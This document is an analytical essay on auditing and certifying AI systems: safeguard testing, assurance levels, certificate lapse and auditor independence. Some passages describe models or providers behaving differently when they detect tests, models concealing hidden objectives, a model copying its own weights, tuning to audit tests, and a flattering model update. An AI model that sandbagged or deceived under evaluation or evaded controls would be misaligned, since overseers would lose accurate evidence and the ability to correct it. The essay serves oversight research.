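Governments have more experience testing what a model can do, but people can easily mistake the results for a verdict on the product. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a recent British test using Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated company network, that testers use to see whether a model can break in. The network's design had passed a security review and included no deliberate way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

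*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, but the result is still strong evidence of capability. It gives 95% confidence that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

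Those conditions did not include OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which the testers had disabled. The AI Security Institute warns in the abstract of its full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, for example in public deployment. The test therefore can't show whether the safeguards would stop a customer from using ChatGPT to break into a company. To certify a claim about the product, an assessor would have to switch the safeguards on and try to get past them.

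If the public product refused to attack the network in all 12 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. The refusals also would not show how the model behaves without its safeguards, so they would not establish that the model is harmless. A regulator needs tests both with and without the safeguards to see how much the refusals depend on them.

### Lessons from defeat devices

A product can also pass a test because it behaves differently during the test than in normal use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing "defeat devices" in diesel cars. This software detected laboratory tests from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen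 oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Laboratory tests hadn't revealed the problem, but researchers at West Virginia University noticed the high emissions when they drove the cars with portable measuring equipment.

An AI provider could do much the same by routing suspected tests to its safer model. The hypothetical provider's assessor would then measure a rate of 0.1%, whatever rate other users were getting. Milder versions can occur without any intent to deceive. Engineers may tune a filter on last year's test questions because those are the examples they have. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody programmed it to.

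Regulators' responses to defeat devices in cars suggest two remedies. US rules prohibit any device that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. A similar rule for AI would prohibit a provider from giving ordinary users weaker safeguards than it gives the assessor, whatever its reason. The European Union added road tests to its laboratory tests in 2017. The equivalent for an AI system is to test it without warning and compare the results with a sample of real conversations. A much higher rate of harmful responses in the real conversations would justify an investigation, though the assessor would have to grade both sets by the same rule and protect users' privacy.

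### Claims that output tests cannot settle

Road tests work because whatever a car emits can be measured at its exhaust. Seth and Sankarapu argue that there is no equivalent for some claims about AI, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective or no tendency to deceive. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model that never had one. A test can refute such a claim by exposing the behavior, but a clean result doesn't verify it. Yet they find that governments increasingly ask for evidence that models lack these properties.

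The argument does little to weaken the 0.5% claim, which is about outputs. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests of behaviour are often sufficient for limits on bias, for robustness and for showing that a capability exists. But the argument does show that the upper bounds above depend on the system treating untested requests like the tested ones. If a model misbehaved on one request in a million, a 2,000-request test would have a 0.2% chance of including such a request.

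They propose that laws state plainly what tests of behaviour can prove, and that outside evaluators start to collect evidence from inside the model. They set out a pilot:

1. The provider makes a claim that someone can check on questions the verifier controls, such as "the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons".
2. As well as refusal rates, the provider supplies three kinds of internal evidence. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request calls for refusal. Activation patching changes parts of that activity to find out which components the refusals depend on. A before-and-after comparison shows whether the mechanism appeared during safety training.
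3. An independent body sets minimum standards in advance. The probe, for instance, must score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
4. The verifier repeats the work inside sealed hardware, so the weights stay secret, and within a fixed computing budget.
5. The verifier publishes the result even if the evidence doesn't hold up.

Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small-scale patching are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching of the largest models is not. They base the standard for probes on research in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Those rates would be impressive in a laboratory, but if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive in actual use, such a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every real detection.

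The pilot also tests whether a model refuses to help with bioweapons, which is an easier claim to test than the ones that motivate the pilot. Refusal concerns the model's outputs, and a good probe for it wouldn't show that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is a related one, that a probe can give reproducible results without measuring what makes the model safe. They reply that three independent kinds of evidence are less likely to mislead evaluators than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to prove less. They would also reconsider their position if, within two to three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by testing behaviour alone.

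The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu comes from research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a system can do even if its model has bad objectives. A regulator can ask whether the deployed system prevents the model from, say, sending money or copying its own weights, without having to know the model's objectives. An assessor can test this by attacking the restrictions. Seth and Sankarapu answer that evidence from such tests is valid only while the restrictions keep working, and that some laws require information about the model itself. Both points are fair, but the second is a reason to change those laws. In a certificate for a deployed system, a claim about the restrictions is more useful than one about the model's objectives, because an assessor can disprove it if it is false.

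## How much confidence a certificate conveys and when it lapses

A regulator who learns that a system passed an audit also needs to know how thorough the audit was and whether the system has changed since. An assurance level indicates how thorough the audit was by grading how much confidence its conclusion warrants. That confidence depends on more than the 95% statistical confidence of a test.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

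Accountants offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for checking information other than past accounts, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), defines engagement risk as the risk of reaching an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the accountant reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggested a material misstatement. Limited assurance must still raise readers' confidence by "clearly more than inconsequential" amounts.

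ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, says in *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)* that the standard applies to a broad range of subjects, so an assessor could presumably apply it to the hypothetical provider's 0.5% claim. A reasonable-assurance report would read "in our opinion, at most 0.5% of harmful requests got a harmful answer", while a limited-assurance report would read "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the rate was above 0.5%". An assessor who did very little checking could truthfully write the limited-assurance sentence, so readers need to know what checks the assessor did.

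Sampling error is only part of engagement risk. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of passing a well-designed test. Suppose also that one in ten providers with a false claim gives test accounts a safer configuration than users get, on purpose or by accident, and always passes. False claims would then pass 14.5% of the time (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%). Extra requests could bring that rate closer to 10%, but only better access could bring it below 10%.

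### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, "functionally tested", evaluators can work without the developer's help. At EAL2, "structurally tested", the developer must provide design information and test results. EAL3 and EAL4 add more methodical checks of the design and testing. EAL5 and EAL6 require semi-formal descriptions of the design, in a restricted notation with fixed meanings. The highest level is EAL7, which CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2023* (2023), the European edition of the standard, calls "formally verified design and tested".

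A product with a higher assurance level isn't necessarily more secure. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) explains that each product has its own Security Target, a document that specifies which security functions are evaluated. A product evaluated at a high level on only a few functions may therefore protect its users less than one evaluated at a lower level on many.

AI certificates could mislead people in the same way. A provider might earn a high level for the claim that its filter logs every block, and a low level for the claim that its assistant rarely gives harmful answers. If it advertised only the high level, customers could easily misread what that level covered, so a level should always appear with its claim. The top of the Common Criteria scale also transfers poorly to AI. Formal verification might work for a router or a limit on an agent's permissions, but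 proving that an assistant's answers are harmless would require a mathematical definition of harm.

### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. The higher levels therefore cover more of the company as well as giving auditors deeper access.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Can detect | Can still miss |
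|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Heavy: auditors accept most statements at face value | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Hidden capabilities, undisclosed systems, any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff interviews | Moderate: auditors rely mainly on their own evidence but assume no active deception | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
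| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and safety decisions; authority to examine anything | Low: auditors check all material claims but assume their monitoring works | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus unannounced inspections and tamper-evident logs | Minimal: auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in cryptography |

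The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

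AAL-1 resembles accountants' limited assurance in both name and wording. Its sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count such light work as an audit.

For the 0.5% claim, the biggest improvement is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor mostly has to trust the provider's assurance that test accounts get the same system as everyone else. An AAL-2 auditor checks this, for example with statistical signatures of the model, and repeats some of the provider's own tests. A regulator should therefore probably ask for at least AAL-2 before relying on a certificate.

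An AAL-2 audit could still miss a provider that deliberately detected tests and changed its system's behaviour during them, as Volkswagen did with its cars. AAL-4 would be an expensive way to catch this, since it includes destroying hardware samples to look for tampering. Unannounced tests from ordinary accounts would cost far less and need no special access.

### Levels for AI agents at banks

Hsu and colleagues grade assurance by who did the testing. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a record of one deployed agent, with a claim that the agent works reliably within four limits:

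- its autonomy, meaning how much it does without human approval
- the setting it works in, such as triage of fraud alerts for retail customers
- the actions it may and may not take
- the controls around it

At Level 1, the bank compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running anything. At Level 2, the bank runs its own tests on the agent. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Levels 1 and 2 are first-party checks in ISO/IEC's terms, so only Level 3 could support a certificate.

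The evidence for each of the four limits can be at a different level, and the Profile's headline level is the lowest of these. The same rule would suit other AI certificates. If an assessor tested the hypothetical provider's two models thoroughly but accepted the provider's claims about the filter without testing them, the certificate should carry the lower level, because the system can't meet the 0.5% limit without the filter.

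The Profile also depends on what people do in practice. If a bank claims that a person approves every important action, but the logs show staff approving everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as more autonomous than the bank says. To see whether reviewers notice errors, they suggest occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal and blocking it before it takes effect.

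### Validity conditions and automatic lapse

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion, even if correct, may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate list the conditions under which it is valid, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the system, and define which changes require a new evaluation. If a condition stopped holding, the certificate would automatically drop to a lower status until someone reviewed it. Some regulators may also be able to withdraw a certificate, but the automatic downgrade would take effect without their action.

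Auditors would check different things at different intervals. Company governance changes slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. New releases and serious incidents would each prompt a review, while automated monitoring would track filters and API behaviour continuously.

Automatic lapse works only if somebody notices the change, so a certificate also needs an expiry date. In both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, a Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. They also mention the stricter option of revoking every Profile after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it with fresh information.

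The log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, which gives a rough guide to how long a certificate should last. If changes occurred at random at that rate, the chance of at least one before expiry would be 7% for a one-month certificate, 19% for three months and 58% for a year. The true chances are higher because that rate is an undercount.

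### Which changes should count

Current rules often refer to "material change" or "substantial modification", but Abraham and Bucknall find that they rarely set a clear behavioural threshold. The European Commission has published an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and doesn't cover many changes to the deployment layer. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

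- **Capability.** The provider must re-evaluate the system fully if its benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, if its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or if it gains a dangerous capability.
- **Drift.** The provider must update its documentation if the system's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold, even if the product name stays the same.
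- **Component.** The provider must log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, routing, retrieval, tools or reasoning budget.

Abraham and Bucknall do not set the thresholds, since these depend on which behaviours people care about. One change can also activate more than one trigger. For example, loosening a filter is a component change, but it may also alter refusals enough to require re-evaluation. The provider would learn whether it had only by running the safety tests on the whole deployed system.

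Their proposal doesn't settle whether a certificate stays in force during the re-evaluation. The Agent Reliability Profile is stricter. Each Profile lists the changes that void it, which ordinarily include a new setting, riskier actions, the removal of a critical control, and a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank's payments agent whose Profile is suspended from the day the vendor ships a new model version until the bank retests the agent. They want smaller changes to require only a partial retest or none, but don't specify which changes would qualify.

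The two proposals also place the burden of proof differently. The capability and drift triggers require measurements showing that behaviour changed, while a Profile can lapse because behaviour *might* have changed. The Profile's approach is safer but requires more retesting.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers of AI devices get some future changes approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts:

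1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining on new data of the same type or accepting images from another make of scanner.
2. A protocol for making and testing the change, with pass marks set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the manufacturer then makes a planned change and follows the protocol, it doesn't need a new submission. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps this structure. The 2024 text recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must stay within the device's intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new review. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek seizure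 or an injunction.

The guidance is not binding, but Congress wrote the plans into law in 2022. The plans are attractive for AI assistants because they separate routine adjustments from changes that need fresh scrutiny. But a certifier would have to consider how approved changes combine. In the example with models A and B, suppose a plan lets the filter's catch rate fall from 90% to 80%, and separately lets the provider change the routing from 80/20 to 50/50. Each change alone keeps the harmful rate within the limit, at 0.40% for the first and 0.35% for the second, but together they raise it to 0.70%. The plan therefore needs a cap on the combined rate, with a test after each change.

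### A new prompt, a new threshold and a new model

The table applies the three approaches to changes in the hypothetical provider's assistant. The entries for the Profile and the FDA-style plan extend rules written for bank agents and medical devices, respectively.

| Change | Three triggers | Agent Reliability Profile | FDA-style plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded system prompt | Log it; update documents if answers drift; re-evaluate if refusals change significantly | Void if the edit could alter tested behaviour; otherwise a partial retest or nothing | Allowed if the plan covers this kind of edit and the new prompt passes the agreed test |
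| Looser filter threshold | Log it; re-evaluate if refusals change significantly | Void or narrower, because a control is weaker | Allowed within an agreed range |
| New model, same product name | Re-evaluate if capabilities or refusals shift past a threshold | Suspended until retested | Probably needs a new review |

The length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect. xAI blamed three lines for Grok's antisemitic posts, and the Claude Code instruction that lowered test scores by 3% was a simple limit on length. Future wording is also hard to describe precisely enough to approve in advance. The provider could instead agree to run a fixed procedure on fresh requests before releasing any new wording, and keep its certificate if the new prompt passes.

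If a filter simply withholds the answers it catches, a stricter threshold cannot raise the rate of harmful answers, so the 0.5% claim still holds and a log entry is enough. If the certificate also limits how often the assistant refuses harmless requests, someone has to recheck that the assistant stays within that limit. A looser threshold could make the 0.5% claim false, so the certificate should lapse unless an approved plan covers the change.

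The certifier can check a looser filter threshold by reusing stored answers, without grading them again. In the disclosure example, 10,000 requests produced 200 harmful answers before filtering, and the filter stopped all but 20. A test of that size establishes the claim with up to 38 failures. The certifier could run the filter at its new setting over the same 200 answers and accept the change if it still stops at least 162. This check assumes that users still send the same mix of requests and that the models haven't changed.

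A certificate that names an exact snapshot does not cover the model that replaces it. Users may not realise this, since they see the same product name, as they did with "deepseek-chat". The provider should have to stop displaying the certificate when it switches models. Providers plan model launches, so they could avoid a gap by having the new system certified beforehand.

Restoring an earlier model would restore its certificate only if the rest of the system were also restored. When OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update that had made the model flattering, it also adjusted the system prompt, so a certificate for the earlier system would not have matched exactly.

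### Constant recertification or a stale certificate

A full audit after every change would be unworkable. Anthropic made at least five changes to Claude Code in about two months in spring 2026, counting reversals. Even at the low end of the AAL-1 cost range, auditing each would have cost $1.5 million. The instruction on length lasted only four days, so it would have been removed before the auditors finished. If every change put the certificate at risk, providers might also delay safety fixes.

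A stale certificate is dangerous because people may rely on it instead of checking for themselves. A year-long certificate for Fable 5's original biology filter, for example, would have misled a regulator for most of the year.

The best compromise is probably to treat each change by its likely effect on the claim. A new model or a weaker safeguard would suspend the certificate at once, unless the certifier had already tested or approved it. An urgent fix that strengthens a safeguard would leave the certificate in force, marked "changed since testing", with perhaps two weeks for a retest. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, and caution auditors against overreacting to them.

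The certifier could also consider how far a system is below the limit when deciding how often to retest it. A system with a harmful rate of 0.2% can get somewhat worse without exceeding a 0.5% limit, while a system at 0.45% has almost no room. Retesting systems with a wide margin less often would save money where the risk is lowest and give providers a reason to do better than the limit.

### Tuning to the trigger tests

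When a test result determines whether a provider has to pay for a re-evaluation, the provider has a reason to keep that result steady. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this problem, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Providers may optimise for the reference tests while the system's behaviour changes in ways those tests don't measure. Changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders private tests, would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

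Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. Auditors can also add canary data, distinctive text that shows whether a model has trained on the questions. But a company can tune a filter or a system prompt to a test without training the model, and canary data wouldn't reveal that.

If a system's score drops when the certifier uses new questions, the certifier can't tell whether the system got worse or the questions got harder. It could find out by testing the version it originally certified on the new questions, so a provider should have to keep that version available, with its prompt and filter, for as long as the certificate lasts.

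A provider could also avoid a trigger by making a large change in small steps. Suppose the certificate's terms require re-evaluation only when the harmful rate rises by more than 0.1 percentage points from one version to the next. Four increases of exactly 0.1 points would take the system from 0.2% to 0.6%, over the limit, without setting off the trigger. Comparing each version with the one the certifier tested, instead of the previous version, prevents this.

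The component trigger is harder to game because it depends on what the provider changed, not on a score. A certifier could pick logged changes at random and retest the system with private questions after each one. The provider wouldn't know in advance which changes the certifier would pick, and it would have to falsify the log to hide one.

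## What makes an assessor independent

Private test questions and random retests help only if the assessor is willing to report a bad result. That depends on independence, and an assessor can be independent of the provider in one way and dependent on it in another. A charity that takes no money from AI companies may still need their permission to test an unreleased model, for example. Independence has at least six parts, and a regulator can check each of them separately:

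- Who selects the assessor? A provider that makes its own choice can shop for a lenient one.
- Who pays? The assessor's accounts show how much of its income comes from one provider.
- Who sets the scope? The contract shows whether the provider excluded its weakest product.
- Who controls access to the system, and can they withdraw it after a bad result?
- Who decides whether to publish the findings, and who can edit them first?
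- Who employs the assessor's staff next? A public register of past jobs and shareholdings would reveal some conflicts, though not all.

The table applies the first five questions to four kinds of assessor. It describes typical arrangements, and individual assessors differ. The four kinds are much alike on the sixth question, because AI companies are a likely next employer for anyone with the right technical skills.

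| | US government testing centre | Commercial auditor | Non-profit evaluator | Academics testing public products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Government | Provider | Provider, for inside access | The researchers themselves |
| Payment | Taxpayers | Provider | Donors, sometimes providers | Universities and grant-makers |
| Scope | Centre, within its agreement with the provider | Contract with the provider | Contract with the provider | The researchers |
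| Access | Provider, by voluntary agreement | Provider | Provider | Provider's terms of service |
| Publication | The administration | Contract with the provider | Contract with the provider | The researchers |

Academics are the most independent assessors on this list, but they have the least access to providers' systems. Gao and colleagues could test 31 endpoints without asking anyone's permission, partly because Meta had published the weights they needed for comparison. They would have needed a provider's permission to inspect its filter logs.

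Brundage and colleagues describe how METR, a non-profit evaluator, read an unredacted safety document from Anthropic and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. But METR did this at Anthropic's invitation. Assessors who rely on such invitations may feel pressure to avoid findings that would lead a company to deny them access to its next model, even if the company doesn't pay them.

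Commercial auditors have the most obvious conflict of interest. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord in which AI companies agreed to bring in outside assessors. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. A firm could therefore judge controls it had helped to design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate" in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which leaves a lot to the companies' judgement.

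### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how independence affects auditors comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's environmental regulator.

From 1996, Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably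 not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
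4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also re-checked some plants that were still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for dust emissions, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

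| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

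About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. This estimate is less certain than the result on false reports, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since they gave mildly polluting plants little reason to change even when reports were accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

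Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four parts, because each plant got the whole package. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. They also caution that the result might fade over time, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

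### What carries over to AI

In commercial AI auditing today, as in Gujarat's old system, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues think this conflict of interest exists in all third-party audit markets, but they don't assume their results would hold in other sectors. Several differences between AI auditing and Gujarat's system would affect how well the reform worked for AI.

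Plants in Gujarat had a legal duty to submit an audit, and the regulator could close those that didn't. Even so, roughly 30% of plants in the trial filed none in a given year, for reasons including closure and claims that the rule didn't apply to them. AI companies mostly take part in outside assessments voluntarily, so a company randomly assigned a strict auditor could decline the audit. Random assignment therefore needs a legal duty behind it, or at least a benefit that a company can get only by passing.

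The pool of AI assessors is also much smaller. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. If only three assessors are qualified to test a given system, its provider will meet each of them again soon, and random assignment does less to prevent a cosy relationship. An AI auditor may also need weeks to learn how a system works. For settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

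Re-checks are in some ways easier for AI than for pollution. A second assessor can grade the same stored answers, which shows whether the first was too lenient. It should also send new requests from ordinary accounts, in case the provider gave the first assessor a safer configuration. The median re-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, and an AI system can change in that time, so the second assessor would need access to the version the first one tested.

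A re-check that uses new requests can differ from the original audit by chance. Suppose an auditor of the hypothetical assistant reports 4 harmful answers to 2,000 harmful requests, and a re-check of the same size finds 12. If both were honest and tested the same system, the auditor would still find four or fewer of those 16 failures about 4% of the time. One gap like this justifies a closer look but not a punishment. Several gaps in the same direction from the same auditor would be much harder to attribute to chance.

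Accuracy pay transfers less well to AI audits. In Gujarat, the re-check was close to the truth because the auditor and the re-checker measured the same chimney with the same equipment. Under the same formula, an AI auditor who found a jailbreak that the re-checker had missed would look inaccurate and could lose money for doing a better job. Bonuses for AI auditors should therefore be reduced for failures they miss, but not for extra failures they find and document. These bonuses would also work only for claims with a measurable answer, such as a refusal rate. A re-check can't produce a reliable number for the quality of a company's safety culture, for example.

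### Who could pay instead

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this rule isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work. For example, an auditor who charges $450,000 a year, the middle of the range for an AAL-1 audit, and expects to keep a client for five more years has $2.25 million in fees at stake. If a critical report raises the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points, it costs the auditor $450,000 on average.

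Some other fields protect auditors' independence by limiting how much of their income may come from a single client, typically to 10% or 15%. Frontier AI has too few companies for this to work easily. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, each paying the same fee, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

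They also list several ways to avoid direct payment by the company. The table adds a likely drawback to each.

| Who pays | Main attraction | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if an auditor understates the risk | They care about insured losses, not harms for which nobody can claim |
| A fund run by a regulator | The company can't reward a lenient auditor | The auditor depends on the regulator's budget and politics |
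| Business customers in high-stakes sectors | They bear some of the risk themselves | Each would prefer that another customer paid |
| A levy on the industry | It spreads the cost, so the rate can be low | If an industry body runs it, the companies still have influence |

A levy could be small. At 0.2% of revenue, a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold would contribute $1 million, which is the low end of what an AAL-2 audit costs.

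Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as possible payers for audits, but they don't recommend a payment model because there is little evidence on any of them. They wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The regulator-run fund has the strongest support so far because it is closest to what the Gujarat trial tested. But that trial combined central payment with random assignment and re-checks, so the evidence for a fund would be much weaker if companies still chose their auditors.

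### California's independence rules

In September 2026, California's governor signed two AI auditing laws together, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Both include rules on independence.

Under the text of SB 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an assessor may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The state agency that writes the detailed criteria must also consider whether the assessor's operations and management are independent of that company and its affiliates. Designated assessors must report each year any funding changes that bear on their independence.

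These rules would have stopped a Gujarat plant from paying extra for a clean report, but not from choosing a lenient auditor or dropping a strict one. The reference to market rates could even cause trouble, because the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for the measurements. California's agency could deal with this by treating a fee as unreasonable if it doesn't cover the cost of the work.

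AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from seeking, negotiating for or accepting employment with the company under audit while taking part in the audit, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It also requires auditors to decline an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions can be exempt from these rules.

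An earlier version, reproduced in ETO's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, was stricter. It barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final law includes neither period, so an auditor could apparently start discussing a job with the company within days of signing the report. The general rule on relationships might still exclude someone who had recently left the company, but the state would have to argue each case.

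A fixed waiting period excludes some of the few people qualified to do an audit. Brundage and colleagues favour waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction, but accept that long ones might be too restrictive. They suggest that people who recently worked for an AI company could do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. Keeping the waiting period for lead auditors seems better than dropping it for everyone, because they have the most influence over the conclusion.

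Confidentiality rules can also limit what an auditor reports. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 describes a ban on auditors disclosing a client's confidential information without the client's written permission, except in listed cases such as a court summons or an official inquiry from a regulator. The ban would protect trade secrets, but the exception for inquiries is of little use if the regulator has no reason to inquire.

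### Testing without permission

An assessor can test a system through an ordinary account without a contract with the provider, but doing so may break the provider's terms of service. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, Cohere has the most explicit restriction, banning use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services for competing products, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking. Cohere also had one of the highest transparency scores, so a provider can publish a lot about its models while restricting outsiders who want to test them.

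Abraham and Bucknall cite one case of enforcement, in July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause of this kind. Press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university the same way. But a researcher who reads the clause can't rule that out, and may choose a different project.

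Providers have understandable reasons for such terms. A rival could use many answers to train a copy of the model, or publish a slanted comparison. A safety test can also look just like an attack, because an assessor checking the 0.5% claim would send thousands of harmful requests. A provider that ignored such traffic would be neglecting its own safeguards.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. It would cover good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, evaluators might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours, but only for people who follow established good practice, and they warn against a situation in which nobody is liable for harm.

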